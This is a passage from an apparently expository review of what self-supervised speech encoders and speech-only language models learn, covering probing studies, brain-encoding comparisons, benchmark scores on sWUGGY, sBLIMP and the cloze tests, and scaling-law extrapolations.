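*Wav2vec-Switch* (2021) specifies that the wrong candidates come from other hidden moments in the same recording. Suppose the hidden stretch is the vowel in "boiled" when the woman calls out that the milk has boiled over. Every wrong candidate has the same voice, the same echo off the kitchen tiles and much the same hiss from the stove, so recognising these does little to identify the right one, but recognising the speech sound helps a lot. Knowing that she is talking about milk adds little, because the "b" and "l" on either side usually rule out most other sounds already. The loss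 therefore favours representing speech sounds strongly, words less and what the words are about least.

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) predicts a cluster for each hidden slice instead of choosing among candidates. In the first round of training, the clusters come from simple acoustic measurements. In the second, the researchers cluster the trained network's internal vectors and train a new network to predict those clusters. Hsu and colleagues found that the clusters' consistency matters more than their quality. *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding* (2026) derives the objectives of both HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from a single framework. One important difference is that wav2vec 2.0 learns its codebook during training, while HuBERT fixes its clusters beforehand. WavLM uses HuBERT's objective but adds noise and other voices to the input.

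All the masked methods let the network hear what comes after the gap, which a listener cannot do. AuriStream, which Tuckute, Kotar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Representing Speech Through Autoregressive Prediction of Cochlear Tokens*, only predicts forwards. A small network first converts the waveform into a picture of its frequencies over time, modelled on the human inner ear. A bottleneck in this network represents the sound as about 200 codes a second, each chosen from 8,192 possible codes. A transformer then predicts the next code. Given the first sound of "she" in several voices, the model completed the word consistently, but given the start of "wash", it sometimes produced "water". It had learned which sounds commonly follow others without any labels for sounds or words.

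### What probes find in each layer

In most of these encoders, information about the sound itself is clearest in the early layers and information about language is clearest in later ones. In the most systematic comparison, *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six encoders on 831 hours of Dutch and tested them for nine kinds of structure. As a control, they ran the same tests on a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on everyday sounds without speech. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, information about acoustic detail peaked first, then phones, then syllables, while most information about words and grammar peaked in the seventh of twelve layers. The information about words and grammar then declined as the last layers returned to the acoustic prediction task. In second-round HuBERT, information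 about phones, syllables and word forms stayed strong through the final layer, but information about grammar and meaning peaked earlier and had faded by then.

**Speakers.** Words spoken by the same person have similar vectors in early layers, and this similarity shrinks in later ones. A classifier trained on frozen vectors can still identify the speaker. Tuckute and colleagues report 81% accuracy with the small HuBERT and 95% with the large WavLM.

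**Phones.** Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, found that probes could read pitch and phone boundaries from the earliest stages of training, whereas phoneme identity emerged as training went on. After training, linear probes for phoneme identity reached 91% on new speakers with the largest HuBERT and 88% with AuriStream.

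Information about word identity peaks a couple of layers deeper than information about phones, according to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025). But a probe that recognises "cat" may only be detecting three phonemes in a row. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tested this by estimating how each phoneme shifts HuBERT's vectors and subtracting that shift. A linear probe still identified words with over 90% accuracy in the best layers. They then subtracted the effect of every sequence of three phonemes. Accuracy dropped substantially for words of three to six phonemes, but stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing the most common word for each sequence.

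HuBERT encodes enough context to mark which word each short slice of speech belongs to, although local sounds alone could have been enough for its training task. Huo and Dunbar point out that a single hidden stretch covers only about three phonemes, and that each target cluster describes one slice without context. They also note that HuBERT may be storing a longer run of sounds rather than representing the word itself.

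**Grammar.** De Heer Kloots and colleagues tested whether distances between word vectors matched the links in a sentence's grammatical structure, such as the link between a verb and its object. The encoders learned sentence structure last. The wav2vec 2.0 model overtook the control on parts of speech after about 25,000 training steps and on sentence structure after about 50,000, compared with 10,000 for most other properties. Sentence structure was also the only property that consistently improved when the researchers doubled the training to 200,000 steps. They cite a 2026 study by Orhan and colleagues in which a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of speech yielded sentence structures about as accurate as those from text models. This is good evidence that a network can learn a good deal of grammar from sound.

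### More phonetic than semantic

Meaning is harder to separate from the other properties of speech. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compares how close encoders place words that sound alike with how close they place words that have similar meanings. If an encoder organised words by meaning, "dog" would be closer to "puppy" than to "dig".

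They took synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. They counted two words as near-homophones if the number of phonemes that must be changed, added or removed to turn one into the other was at most 40% of the longer word's length, which was true of only one random pair in a thousand. They then cut individual words out of audiobook recordings, fed each to the encoder on its own, averaged the resulting vectors and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, using random pairs as the baseline.

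Vectors for near-homophones were closer together than vectors for synonyms in every layer of all six encoders, which included versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Synonyms were still closer than random pairs, so the vectors held a little information about meaning. The ranking was the same when one word was English and the other came from one of six other languages.

Choi and colleagues also undermined some of the evidence that speech encoders represent meaning. Encoders scored over 99% on a popular test of understanding spoken commands, such as a request to change the language. But a simple classifier scored 100% when given only how many times each word appeared in a command, with no information about what the words meant, so the test could be passed by recognising words.

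The synonym experiment also has a weakness, which Huo and Dunbar raise. Cosine similarity treats all 768 or more numbers in a vector alike, so an encoder could store meaning accurately in a few of them with little effect on the similarity score. Placing "dog" near "dig" is not a fault either, since the words do sound alike. Cutting words out of their sentences also removed context that a network might have used to work out their meaning. The experiment therefore cannot measure how much meaning the vectors contain, only what dominates them.

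To measure that, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, trained linear probes to find meaning wherever it was stored. Each probe mapped an encoder's average vector for a spoken sentence into the space of SONAR, a text encoder that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors whatever their language. The test was to pick the right English translation out of 350 sentences. Guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time, and an untrained encoder did barely better.

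With a separate probe for each language, the best encoder, w2v-BERT 2.0, averaged 36% outside English and exceeded 75% for several widely spoken languages. A probe can do this partly by learning which sounds go with which meanings in that language. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier therefore also trained probes on every language except the one they tested. With the largest encoder, OmniASR, which has about 7 billion parameters, these probes scored 33%, compared with 30% for probes trained on the language itself. They had more training data, but none of it could have taught them which sounds go with which meanings in the test language specifically. Shared names don't fully explain the result either, since the score was still 31% after names in the candidate sentences were replaced with placeholders. OmniASR seems to have learned to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar directions across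 languages, without text or translations. Similar-sounding words in related languages may account for some of this.

The results also support the prediction that encoders capture more meaning as they are scaled up, at least where speech is plentiful. Between the 300-million-parameter OmniASR and the largest, accuracy rose from 14% to 68% for languages with a lot of recorded speech, but only from 6% to 12% for those with little. Size was not the only factor, since w2v-BERT 2.0 scored higher than the largest OmniASR with a twelfth of its parameters. Using text was a far more efficient way to improve accuracy than adding parameters. Training the largest OmniASR to transcribe speech raised its average from 30% to as much as 82%.

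Some of the apparent meaning was acoustic. WavLM, trained only on English, scored 13% on the other languages but 48% on Bible recordings with one reader per language. WavLM almost certainly did not learn the Bible in dozens of languages, so Krahn and Fosler-Lussier conclude that probes exploit regularities in a single reader's voice and recording conditions. Probing one speaker's recordings is therefore likely to overestimate how much meaning an encoder represents.

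### Whether a better objective helps

If the objective explains why encoders favour sound over meaning, a different objective might change that. AuriStream's results are somewhat encouraging. Tuckute and colleagues measured how similar its vectors are for word pairs such as "water" and "river", and compared this with people's ratings of how similar the words are. On natural recordings, AuriStream matched the ratings better than HuBERT and WavLM did, although it was worse at identifying words. But all of these encoders agreed only weakly with people. AuriStream's correlation with the ratings was 0.125 and the large WavLM's was 0.105, where 1 is perfect agreement.

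In *SpidR*, Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025) tried to learn better speech units instead. SpidR trains one network, the student, on audio with stretches masked out, while a slowly updated copy of it, the teacher, receives the full audio. At each of the top eight layers, each teacher vector falls into one of 256 clusters, and the student's matching layer predicts which one. An earlier system, DinoSR, made all these predictions from the student's final layer, and its clusters tended to collapse until only a few were in use. Predicting each layer's clusters from the matching student layer prevented this. Training SpidR took one day on 16 GPUs.

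The table compares encoders trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks. The phone error rate is how often a sound was closer to a different phone than to the same phone in another voice. Word retrieval measures whether recordings of the same word are each other's nearest neighbours. The last three columns give the scores of identical small language models trained on each encoder's units. Guessing would score 50%.

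| Encoder | Phone errors | Word retrieval | Real words | Grammar | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.3% | 44.8% | 62.3% | 53.3% | 66.0% |
| HuBERT | 4.0% | 46.1% | 65.5% | 55.6% | 68.8% |
| WavLM | 3.5% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| SpidR | 3.7% | 66.5% | 71.9% | 59.5% | 70.5% |

SpidR's gains over HuBERT are clear for words and grammar but small for story endings, the only test here that requires some understanding of events. When Poli and colleagues increased the amount of training speech from 600 to 60,000 hours, language models trained on SpidR units kept a constant lead over those trained on HuBERT units. Text models trained on the same books improved faster than both, especially on story endings.

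So SpidR makes the sounds of language easier to extract from its representations, as Poli and colleagues intended. They did not repeat the synonym test, and nothing in their results suggests that SpidR would reverse the outcome. Training an encoder on something besides speech may do more to help it represent meaning. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) compared ten encoders and found that those trained with images as well as speech were better at judging whether two spoken sentences meant similar things.

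### Comparing encoders with the brain

The vectors of speech encoders can be used to predict, very well, activity in the brain of someone listening to the same speech. One possible explanation is that the networks understand speech much as people do. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, asked how much of the match comes from simpler properties of speech. *PLOS Computational Biology* published the study in October 2026.

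They used public recordings from nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls and listened to 30 minutes of the radio programme and podcast *This American Life*. After discarding noisy electrodes, they had 1,268. They predicted activity at each electrode, four times a second, with linear models based on the vectors of three networks: HuBERT, WavLM and the encoder of Whisper. They also built linear models from six families of features that people can interpret:

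- a spectrogram of the last half-second
- patterns in how the spectrum changes over time
- whether anyone was speaking
- the phonemes
- the part of speech and grammatical role of each word
- the meaning of each word, given by GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sentence describes a physical action

To separate the contributions, they used variance partitioning. Let R²(A) be the share of the variation in brain activity that a model explains using a set of features A. Then

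shared(A, B) = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B together)

Suppose an encoder explains 10% of the variation, the simple features explain 9%, and both together explain 11%. The shared part is 8%, so the simple features account for four-fifths of what the encoder explains.

In the actual results, the six families accounted for more than 95% of the match between encoder and brain in the earliest layers and more than 75% in the latest. Spectral detail became weaker in later layers, while phonemes, grammar and meaning became stronger. Most of the encoders' agreement with the brain is therefore not mysterious. But the remainder grew with depth and network size, and nobody yet knows what it consists of.

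Shimizu and colleagues then isolated meaning by measuring the brain activity that GPT-4's answers explained and the other five families could not. They focused on part of Broca's area, a region involved in processing word meaning. An encoder's vectors could account for about 40% of this activity. The share was higher for larger networks and, for HuBERT and WavLM, rose as context increased to five seconds. An earlier study by Oota and colleagues had concluded that speech models lack the kind of meaning the brain responds to. Shimizu and colleagues suggest that study used too small a Whisper model and looked at the wrong layers.

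Whisper learned from transcripts, so only HuBERT and WavLM can show what a network learns from sound alone. Whisper had the highest share, at 44%, compared with 39% for WavLM and 37% for HuBERT. When the researchers also controlled for how common and predictable each word was, the shares fell to 40%, 32% and 28%, respectively. The two networks trained without text still captured some meaning, but transcripts probably helped Whisper capture more. The evidence comes from nine people and one story, and other properties of the words could explain part of the overlap.

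### What a readable fact does and doesn't establish

Phones, words and, to a lesser degree, sentence meaning count as learned under Li and colleagues' conditions for a world model, because probes on acoustic measurements or untrained networks do far worse. It is less clear whether phones are also emergent, since second-round HuBERT is trained to predict clusters that already match phones fairly well. Words and grammar are better candidates for emergence.

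The causal condition remains largely untested. An encoder's vectors may contain the speaker's identity or a word's meaning without its predictions depending on either. Huo and Dunbar edited vectors, as in the Othello experiment, and found that subtracting phonemes made it easier to group recordings of the same word. But they did not feed the edited vectors back into the encoder to see what it would predict. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose suppressing word forms during training to see whether grammar still develops. Shimizu and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and suggest removing or altering parts of the network.

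Even an encoder that used word meanings might represent little about the world. It could place "ferry" near "boat" without representing where the Dover ferry goes. Picking a sentence's translation out of 350 unrelated sentences requires the gist, which a few recognisable words often provide. The equivalent of the Othello board would be a situation that changes as people talk. A probe would have to detect a clean floor after "she wiped up the milk", but a dirty one after "she went to fetch a cloth". None of the probes described here tests for anything like this. The encoders may also have had little chance to learn to track such changes, since de Heer Kloots and colleagues trained theirs on clips of 2 to 20 seconds and AuriStream processes about 20 seconds at a time.

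## What language models trained only on speech can and cannot do

An encoder only supplies the units. If a network trained on speech has learned how stories tend to go, or where the Dover ferry docks, that knowledge should show up in the language model that predicts one unit after another. Researchers can test the model's predictions without a probe.

### Choosing between two recordings

Most published scores come from four tests that work like those in BabySLM. The model is given two recordings and should assign the right one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The model doesn't have to produce any speech, so the tests work even for models whose output is hard to follow.

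sWUGGY tests vocabulary with pairs such as "brick" and "blick". The invented word always follows the sound patterns of English, so a model must have learned which of the permitted sequences are words. sBLIMP tests grammar with two sentences that differ as little as possible. An item might set "the kettle is boiling" against "the kettle are boiling".

The other two tests use about 4,000 everyday stories of five sentences each. A model receives the first four sentences and two candidates for the last. For example, the first four might be "A boy takes his ice cream out of the freezer. He leaves it on a sunny windowsill. The phone rings. He talks for an hour." The right ending is that he comes back to a puddle. In Topic Cloze, the wrong ending comes from another story picked at random. In Story Cloze, the wrong ending fits the same story on the surface, such as the boy finding the ice cream too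 hard to eat. Cuervo and Marxer therefore treat Topic Cloze as a test of staying on topic and Story Cloze as a test of common sense. Poli and colleagues used Topic Cloze to compare HuBERT and SpidR units, so their story scores provide little evidence about common sense.

### Scores since GSLM

GSLM did a little better than guessing on most of these tests. Google's AudioLM followed in 2023, with one language model for semantic tokens and two more that fill in the acoustic detail. It scored ten points higher than GSLM on grammar. In 2024, Cuervo and Marxer's best model, with 823 million parameters, got the highest scores yet for a speech-only model on both story tests. Its training data included short stories read aloud by a computer, which helped.

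Two systems use longer units, each roughly a syllable. *ZeroSyl* (2026) describes one trained on 6,000 hours of audiobooks. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) describes the other, SylReg-LM, which has only 85 million parameters. Pythia, in the second-to-last row below, is a text model evaluated on written versions of the same tests.

| | Words (sWUGGY) | Grammar (sBLIMP) | Topic Cloze | Story Cloze |
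|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | 64.8% | 54.2% | 66.6% | 53.3% |
| AudioLM | 71.5% | 64.7% | – | – |
| 823M model (2024) | – | 61.3% | 78.0% | 56.7% |
| ZeroSyl | 68.0% | 60.5% | – | – |
| SylReg-LM | 68.3% | 64.3% | 71.1% | 54.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B (text) | – | 80.0% | 97.5% | 76.2% |
| People | – | – | 90.2% | 79.9% |

Scores just above 50% overstate a model's ability, because guessing alone would score about 50%. If a model can answer a share k of the items and guesses the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1. On Story Cloze, k is 7% for GSLM, 13% for the 823M model, 52% for Pythia and 60% for people. No model's answers split so neatly into known and guessed, but k gives a fairer idea of the gaps than the raw scores do. Pythia also has eight times as many parameters as the 823M model, so not all of the gap between them is due to speech.

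Progress was slow for a while. The syllable-based systems did not beat AudioLM's grammar score, though SylReg-LM came close with a very small model. The best vocabulary score of 2025, 71.9% for a small model trained on SpidR units, was barely higher than AudioLM's. Vocabulary scores also depend a good deal on how familiar the test words are. ZeroSyl scored 78.6% when the test included only words that occur in LibriSpeech.

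The largest recent advance is from November 2026. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026), in *GSLM2*, trained speech-only models with up to 6.5 billion parameters on up to six million hours of speech. They argue that a single string of units has to do two incompatible jobs, preserving fine differences between sounds and exposing the larger patterns of language. GSLM2 therefore takes units from several layers of its encoder at once. A transformer reads the combined history of all these streams, and a smaller network then predicts the next unit in each stream in turn, taking account of those it has already chosen for the same moment. If qᵤ is the set of J units at moment u, then

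P(qᵤ | past) = ∏ P(qⱼ,ᵤ | past, q₁,ᵤ, …, qⱼ₋₁,ᵤ), with j running from 1 to J

The encoder, SpidR 2.0, also learns its units during training, which makes a separate round of k-means clustering unnecessary.

Higuchi and colleagues report that GSLM2 outperformed competitive systems trained on both speech and text on sWUGGY, sBLIMP and Topic Cloze, and reduced the gap with text models on these tests by about two orders of magnitude. This is strong evidence against the view that a speech model needs text to learn words and grammar. It is weaker evidence about common sense, because it includes only one of the two story tests, Topic Cloze, which a model can pass by staying on topic.

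### Sixteen minutes of speech

Speech models find it far easier to choose the better of two short recordings than to tell a story. Listeners could not distinguish AudioLM's seven-second continuations from the real ones, but seven seconds is too short to show whether a model can sustain a plot. The output of most speech models degrades soon after that.

Park, Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models*, built SpeechSSM to continue speech for much longer. In an ordinary transformer, each new unit takes more computation to generate than the last, because the network attends to everything before it. Two-thirds of SpeechSSM's blocks instead compress the past into a state of fixed size, and the rest attend only to a limited window of past units, so memory use stays constant however long the model runs. Park and colleagues tested it on up to 16 minutes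 of speech, or 24,000 units.

SpeechSSM is called textless because it generates speech without writing text first, but its starting weights came from RecurrentGemma, which had trained on two trillion text tokens. The encoder that produces its speech units had also learned partly from transcripts. A second version started from random weights but used the same encoder. When a language model compared transcripts of four-minute continuations from the two versions, it picked the second version 42% of the time, so the text weights helped, but not by a large margin.

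To measure coherence, Park and colleagues gave each model ten seconds of an audiobook, transcribed what it generated, and split the transcript into 100-word segments. They used a text-embedding model to measure how similar each segment was to the opening. For the 2-billion-parameter SpeechSSM, similarity fell from 0.55 in the first 100 words to 0.48 after 600 words, and was still 0.47 after 1,800. For the real audiobooks, it fell from 0.56 to 0.50 over the first 600 words. TWIST, which had to be restarted repeatedly from the last three seconds of its own output, had fallen to 0.43 after 600 words.

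One published SpeechSSM sample opens with two men, Henry and Philip, talking about making a fortune. Minutes later there is still a Philip, the prose still sounds like an old novel, and a Prince Albert who has joined the story keeps reappearing. But "the great buildings resembled the pile of beer", and the guests at a party demand that somebody fetch the guests. The names, vocabulary and narrative style persist, but what the characters want or have just done is lost. A similarity score cannot distinguish a continuing character from a recurring name, so SpeechSSM's nearly flat curve is weak evidence that it keeps track of a situation.

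SpeechSSM's speech kept sounding natural over several minutes, but its content was much weaker. Listeners rated five-second excerpts from each minute as natural as real recordings, at about 4.1 out of 5. When a language model compared four-minute transcripts with those of the real continuations, it never preferred one from any of the speech models, including a SpeechSSM with 9 billion parameters. A version trained on 216,000 hours of spontaneous monologue sounded more informal and was about as coherent from sentence to sentence.

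SpeechSSM also gives reason for caution about the likelihood tests. It scored only 55.8% on sWUGGY, well below GSLM, even though listeners found GSLM's speech much less natural. Park and colleagues attribute the low score to SpeechSSM's large vocabulary of 32,000 units. People can say "brick" in many ways, and each way gives a somewhat different string of units. With more units to choose from, the model spreads the word's probability over more strings, so the single recording in the test gets a smaller share. Small differences in score between models that use different units therefore mean little.

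### Recalling facts

Unlike these tests, Known-1000 measures whether a model can recall specific facts. It uses factual sentences that break off before the answer, like "the capital of Norway is". For *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (October 2026), Chou, Zhou and Livescu turned the sentences into speech and had each model continue them five times. They transcribed the results and counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the transcript.

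| Model | Where text came in | First try | Any of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, reading and writing text | all training | 46.8% | 77.9% |
| MiMo-Audio-7B, writing text as it speaks | speech training included text | 26.0% | 49.5% |
| SpiritLM 7B, answering in text | starting weights and speech training | 15.1% | 31.8% |
| SpiritLM 7B, answering in speech | starting weights and speech training | 8.6% | 23.5% |
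| SLAM-Large | starting weights | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama-Mimi-8B | starting weights | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-Mimi-1.3B | starting weights | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Chou, Zhou and Livescu group the models in the bottom three rows as "without text supervision", but the phrase describes only their training on speech, so these rows don't show how much a model can learn from sound alone. Llama-Mimi started from the weights of Llama 3 text models (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, *Llama-Mimi*, 2025), and SLAM-Large started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, another text model (Maimon, Elmakies and Adi, *slam large* model card, 2025). If a text model with 0.6 billion parameters gets nearly half of the answers right at the first try, Llama-Mimi-8B very probably started with most of these facts and could no longer produce them in speech.

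Speech training may have overwritten the facts, or they may still be in the weights but impossible to retrieve with a spoken prompt. There is some evidence for both. In Chou, Zhou and Livescu's own models, mixing ordinary text into the speech training raised the number of correct spoken answers, which suggests that training without text causes some forgetting. SpiritLM gave almost twice as many correct answers in text as in speech on the first try, although the prompts were the same. It therefore failed to say at least some facts that it could write, or said them too unclearly for the transcriber to recognise.

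So the comparison is not a clean test of whether a network can learn facts from sound. It is still informative, because facts learned from the recordings would have raised the scores whatever the starting weights contained. Llama-Mimi evidently learned very few of these facts from its 240,000 hours of audio in a form that it could express in speech. But its training was poorly suited to learning facts, because Sugiura and colleagues cut every recording to 20 seconds at most and the network had to use much of its capacity for acoustic detail. The smaller version could not count reliably. Given the numbers from one to six, it continued with seven and nine and then produced nonsense.

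SLAM-Large scored 61.5% on Story Cloze and 85.3% on Topic Cloze, better than any speech-only model in the table of likelihood scores, but it completed about one in eighty of the facts in Known-1000. Its developers trained it on audiobooks and synthetic stories and warn users not to treat its output as factual. Picking sensible endings evidently requires very little of the knowledge that Known-1000 tests.

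A fair test would use a model that started from random weights and learned only from speech. GSLM2 is the obvious candidate, since Meta has released its models and trained them on up to 25 times as much speech as Llama-Mimi. If it completed even a tenth of the sentences, that would be the best evidence so far that a model can learn about the world from speech alone. A score near zero would be harder to interpret, because even six million hours of speech may rarely include facts such as the capital of Norway.

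### Which property of speech does the damage

Speech differs from text in several ways, and comparing finished models cannot show which differences matter. In *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed one property at a time. They represented about 50,000 hours of transcribed audiobooks in six ways, from ordinary text to HuBERT units, and trained an identical 1.1-billion-parameter network from random weights on each version.

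The last column gives the perplexity of the text that each network generated, after transcription where necessary. Lower is better.

| Version of the material | Items per second | Words | Grammar | Topic Cloze | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in word pieces | 4.5 | 85.1% | 74.9% | 73.6% | 51 |
| Text in letters | 14.5 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 55 |
| Phones in common groups | 4.0 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 59 |
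| Single phones | 10.0 | 85.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% | 69 |
| Phones repeated for as long as they last | 50 | 85.5% | 66.2% | 58.3% | 130 |
| HuBERT units | 50 | 50.8% | 57.3% | 52.9% | 313 |

Replacing letters with phones did almost no harm on the three likelihood tests, though the generated text became somewhat worse. This suggests that a model may still be able to learn meaning from speech encoders that are more phonetic than semantic. Letters mostly stand for sounds too, and text models learn meaning from them. A network given a clean string of phones from an audiobook could apparently learn nearly as much as one given the printed text.

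The next step repeated each phone for as long as the speaker held it, which made the strings five times longer. Word recognition did not get worse, but the grammar and topic scores each fell by about eight points. This step also required the network to predict durations, so either that or the extra length may have caused the drop.

The last step, to HuBERT units, reduced performance the most. The network could barely distinguish real words from invented ones, and perplexity more than doubled. Wang and colleagues attribute this to acoustic variation. The same word still produces different HuBERT units in different voices, and the network has to learn that these are one word before it can learn much about how the word is used. The researchers also examined predictions from intermediate layers and found that networks trained on word pieces distinguished real words from invented ones in early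 layers, while those trained on repeated phones did so only in much later layers.

This conclusion is plausible, but 50.8% is suspiciously low. GSLM scored 64.8% on the same test, and Poli and colleagues' small model with HuBERT units scored 65.5% after training on less speech. Wang and colleagues used 2,048 clusters and did not merge repeats, and Lakhotia and colleagues had already found that finer clustering makes words harder to learn. The last step also changed how the units were derived, in addition to the acoustics. The phone labels came from aligning the recordings with their transcripts, whereas the HuBERT units were learned without labels, so any errors in distinguishing sounds count as acoustic variation here. The harm from repetition is better established than the size of the final drop.

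Inconsistent strings might also explain why Cuervo and Marxer gained nothing by merging common runs of HuBERT units. Grouping phones raised the topic score by four points in Wang and colleagues' experiment, presumably because a common group of phones is often a word or a syllable. If the units for a word change from speaker to speaker, common runs of units are less likely to correspond to words or syllables.

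### Emotion, voices and rooms

The variation that makes words hard to learn also carries information that a transcript leaves out, and some speech models can use it to do things that a text model cannot. Chou, Zhou and Livescu tested whether models detect emotion. They synthesised 96 sets of three sentences, one happy, one sad and one angry. The sentences in each set begin with the same neutral words, such as "I noticed that the bread in the kitchen". Each model received only these shared words, spoken with the emotion of the full sentence, and a classifier then judged the emotion of the model's continuation. A text model would receive identical input for all three sentences, so it could match the intended emotion only a third of the time on average.

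Llama-Mimi-8B's continuations matched the emotion of the spoken prompt 60% of the time, as judged by a classifier. That is a good result, since the classifier identified the intended emotion in the prompts themselves only 78% of the time. SLAM-Large and the basic SpiritLM, which work with HuBERT units, scored 34%, no better than a text model would. A version of SpiritLM with extra units for pitch and style reached 51%. This almost reverses the ranking for factual recall. Llama-Mimi-8B matched 89% of the sad prompts but only 47% of the angry ones. Chou, Zhou and Livescu call the study preliminary because it relies on a single classifier. A model could also do well by continuing at the same pitch and pace, without representing what the speaker feels.

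Llama-Mimi is also sensitive to a recording's surroundings. Sugiura and colleagues tested it on SALMon, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives a natural recording a higher probability than a version with an unnatural acoustic change. Llama-Mimi-1.3B did so 92% of the time for changes of room and 85% for changes of speaker, compared with 59% and 69% for TWIST, a model of similar size. Text cannot have taught Llama-Mimi what a change of room sounds like, so even though it started from Llama 3's weights, this is fairly clean evidence that it learned something from sound.

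Modelling acoustic detail came at the expense of language. Sugiura and colleagues trained another version in which errors on the semantic tokens counted a hundred times as much. Its Topic Cloze score rose from 64% to 68%, but its room score fell from 92% to 74%. Giving the model more acoustic codes per frame likewise made it better at preserving a speaker's voice but worse at producing sensible speech. SpeechSSM avoids this trade-off by leaving the voice to a separate synthesiser, which copies it from a three-second sample, so its language model does not need to represent the speaker.

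SALMon also tests whether a model connects the sound of a recording with what the speaker is talking about. In one set of pairs, the choice is again between two recordings, one with a voice whose emotion suits the words and one with a voice whose emotion doesn't. Another set does the same with background noise. Llama-Mimi-1.3B scored 48.5% and 53.5%, about what guessing would give, and the best score among the six models tested was 59.5%. In the kitchen where the milk has boiled over, such a model might represent the echo off the tiles and the words about the milk, but not the connection between those words and the hiss from the stove. The training recordings may partly explain this. An audiobook reader describes a storm at sea from a quiet room, so a network can learn little from the recording about how background noise relates to words.

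## How ability grows with computing power and hours of speech

Apart from GSLM2, the speech-only models tested so far are small, and they learned from far less language than text models do. They may be weak at common sense because speech is poor training data, or only because nobody has trained a big enough model on enough speech. Testing this directly would be very expensive, so researchers train many small models, measure how fast they improve, and extrapolate the trend.

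### A scaling law for speech units

Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 networks with between 20 million and 823 million parameters, giving each one between 2 and 100 speech units per parameter. They then fitted the loss on held-out speech with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training units, and E is the loss of an ideal model. The table compares the constants for speech with those that other researchers had found for text.

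| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech units | 1.73 | 13.9 | 39.8 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Text | 1.87 | 521 | 1,488 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The exponents α and β matter most, because they set how quickly the loss falls towards E as the model and the data grow. Both are smaller for speech.

Training a transformer takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for every unit of training data, for a total of C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, a larger model must be trained on less speech. The fit implies that, as C increases, the loss is lowest when N and D grow in nearly equal proportion. The loss above E then shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is about C^−0.12 for speech and C^−0.18 for text. Halving it takes roughly 290 times as much computing power for speech, but only about 50 times for text.

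Besides loss, Cuervo and Marxer plotted test scores against computing power. Until a score begins to level off, it roughly follows a power law, Q ∝ C^γ, where Q is the share of correct answers and C is computing power. On grammar, γ is 0.021 for speech and 0.066 for text. On Story Cloze, the test of common sense, it is 0.017 for speech and 0.046 for text.

### What "three orders of magnitude" means

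Cuervo and Marxer concluded that the linguistic abilities of speech models grow up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than those of text models. Three orders of magnitude is roughly the increase in computing power a speech model needs to match each tenfold increase for a text model. Ten times as much computing power multiplies a text model's grammar score by 10^0.066, or about 1.16. To improve by the same factor, a speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021) times as much, which is 10^3.1, or about 1,400. The gap keeps widening because each further tenfold increase for the text model requires another factor of 1,400 for the speech model, so a hundredfold increase in the text model's computing power corresponds to about a two-millionfold increase in the speech model's.

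Specialists have described the result in two different ways, neither of which follows from the exponents. Cuervo and Marxer's estimate of up to a thousand times the computing power sounds like a fixed multiple. *Slamming* (Maimon, Elmakies and Adi, 2025) summarises the same study as showing that speech models need about three times as much data.

The exponents give a rough estimate of how much computing power a speech model would need to match a particular text model. The best speech model in the study had 823 million parameters and trained on 82 billion units, which took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The text model Pythia 6.9B trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10²². Raising a score from Q₁ to Q₂ takes (Q₂/Q₁)^(1/γ) times as much computing power. On Story Cloze, going from the speech model's 56.7% to Pythia's 76.2% would therefore take (76.2/56.7)^(1/0.017), or about 36 million,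 times as much.

| Test | γ, text | γ, speech | Speech increase per tenfold text increase | FLOPs to match Pythia 6.9B | Hours of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic Cloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | 36 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 100 million |
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 1,400 times | 10²⁶ | 700 million |
| Story Cloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | 500 times | 10²⁸ | 7 billion |

The last column assumes that model size and the amount of data grow in equal proportion, starting from the 823-million-parameter model, and that an hour of speech yields 68,000 units, the average in Cuervo and Marxer's collection. Recordings count again each time the model trains on them.

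These totals are about 250 times, 10,000 times and over a million times the computing power Pythia used. The middle total is in the range where some laws already place duties on AI developers. Common sense, the ability closest to a world model, requires by far the most computing power of the three.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

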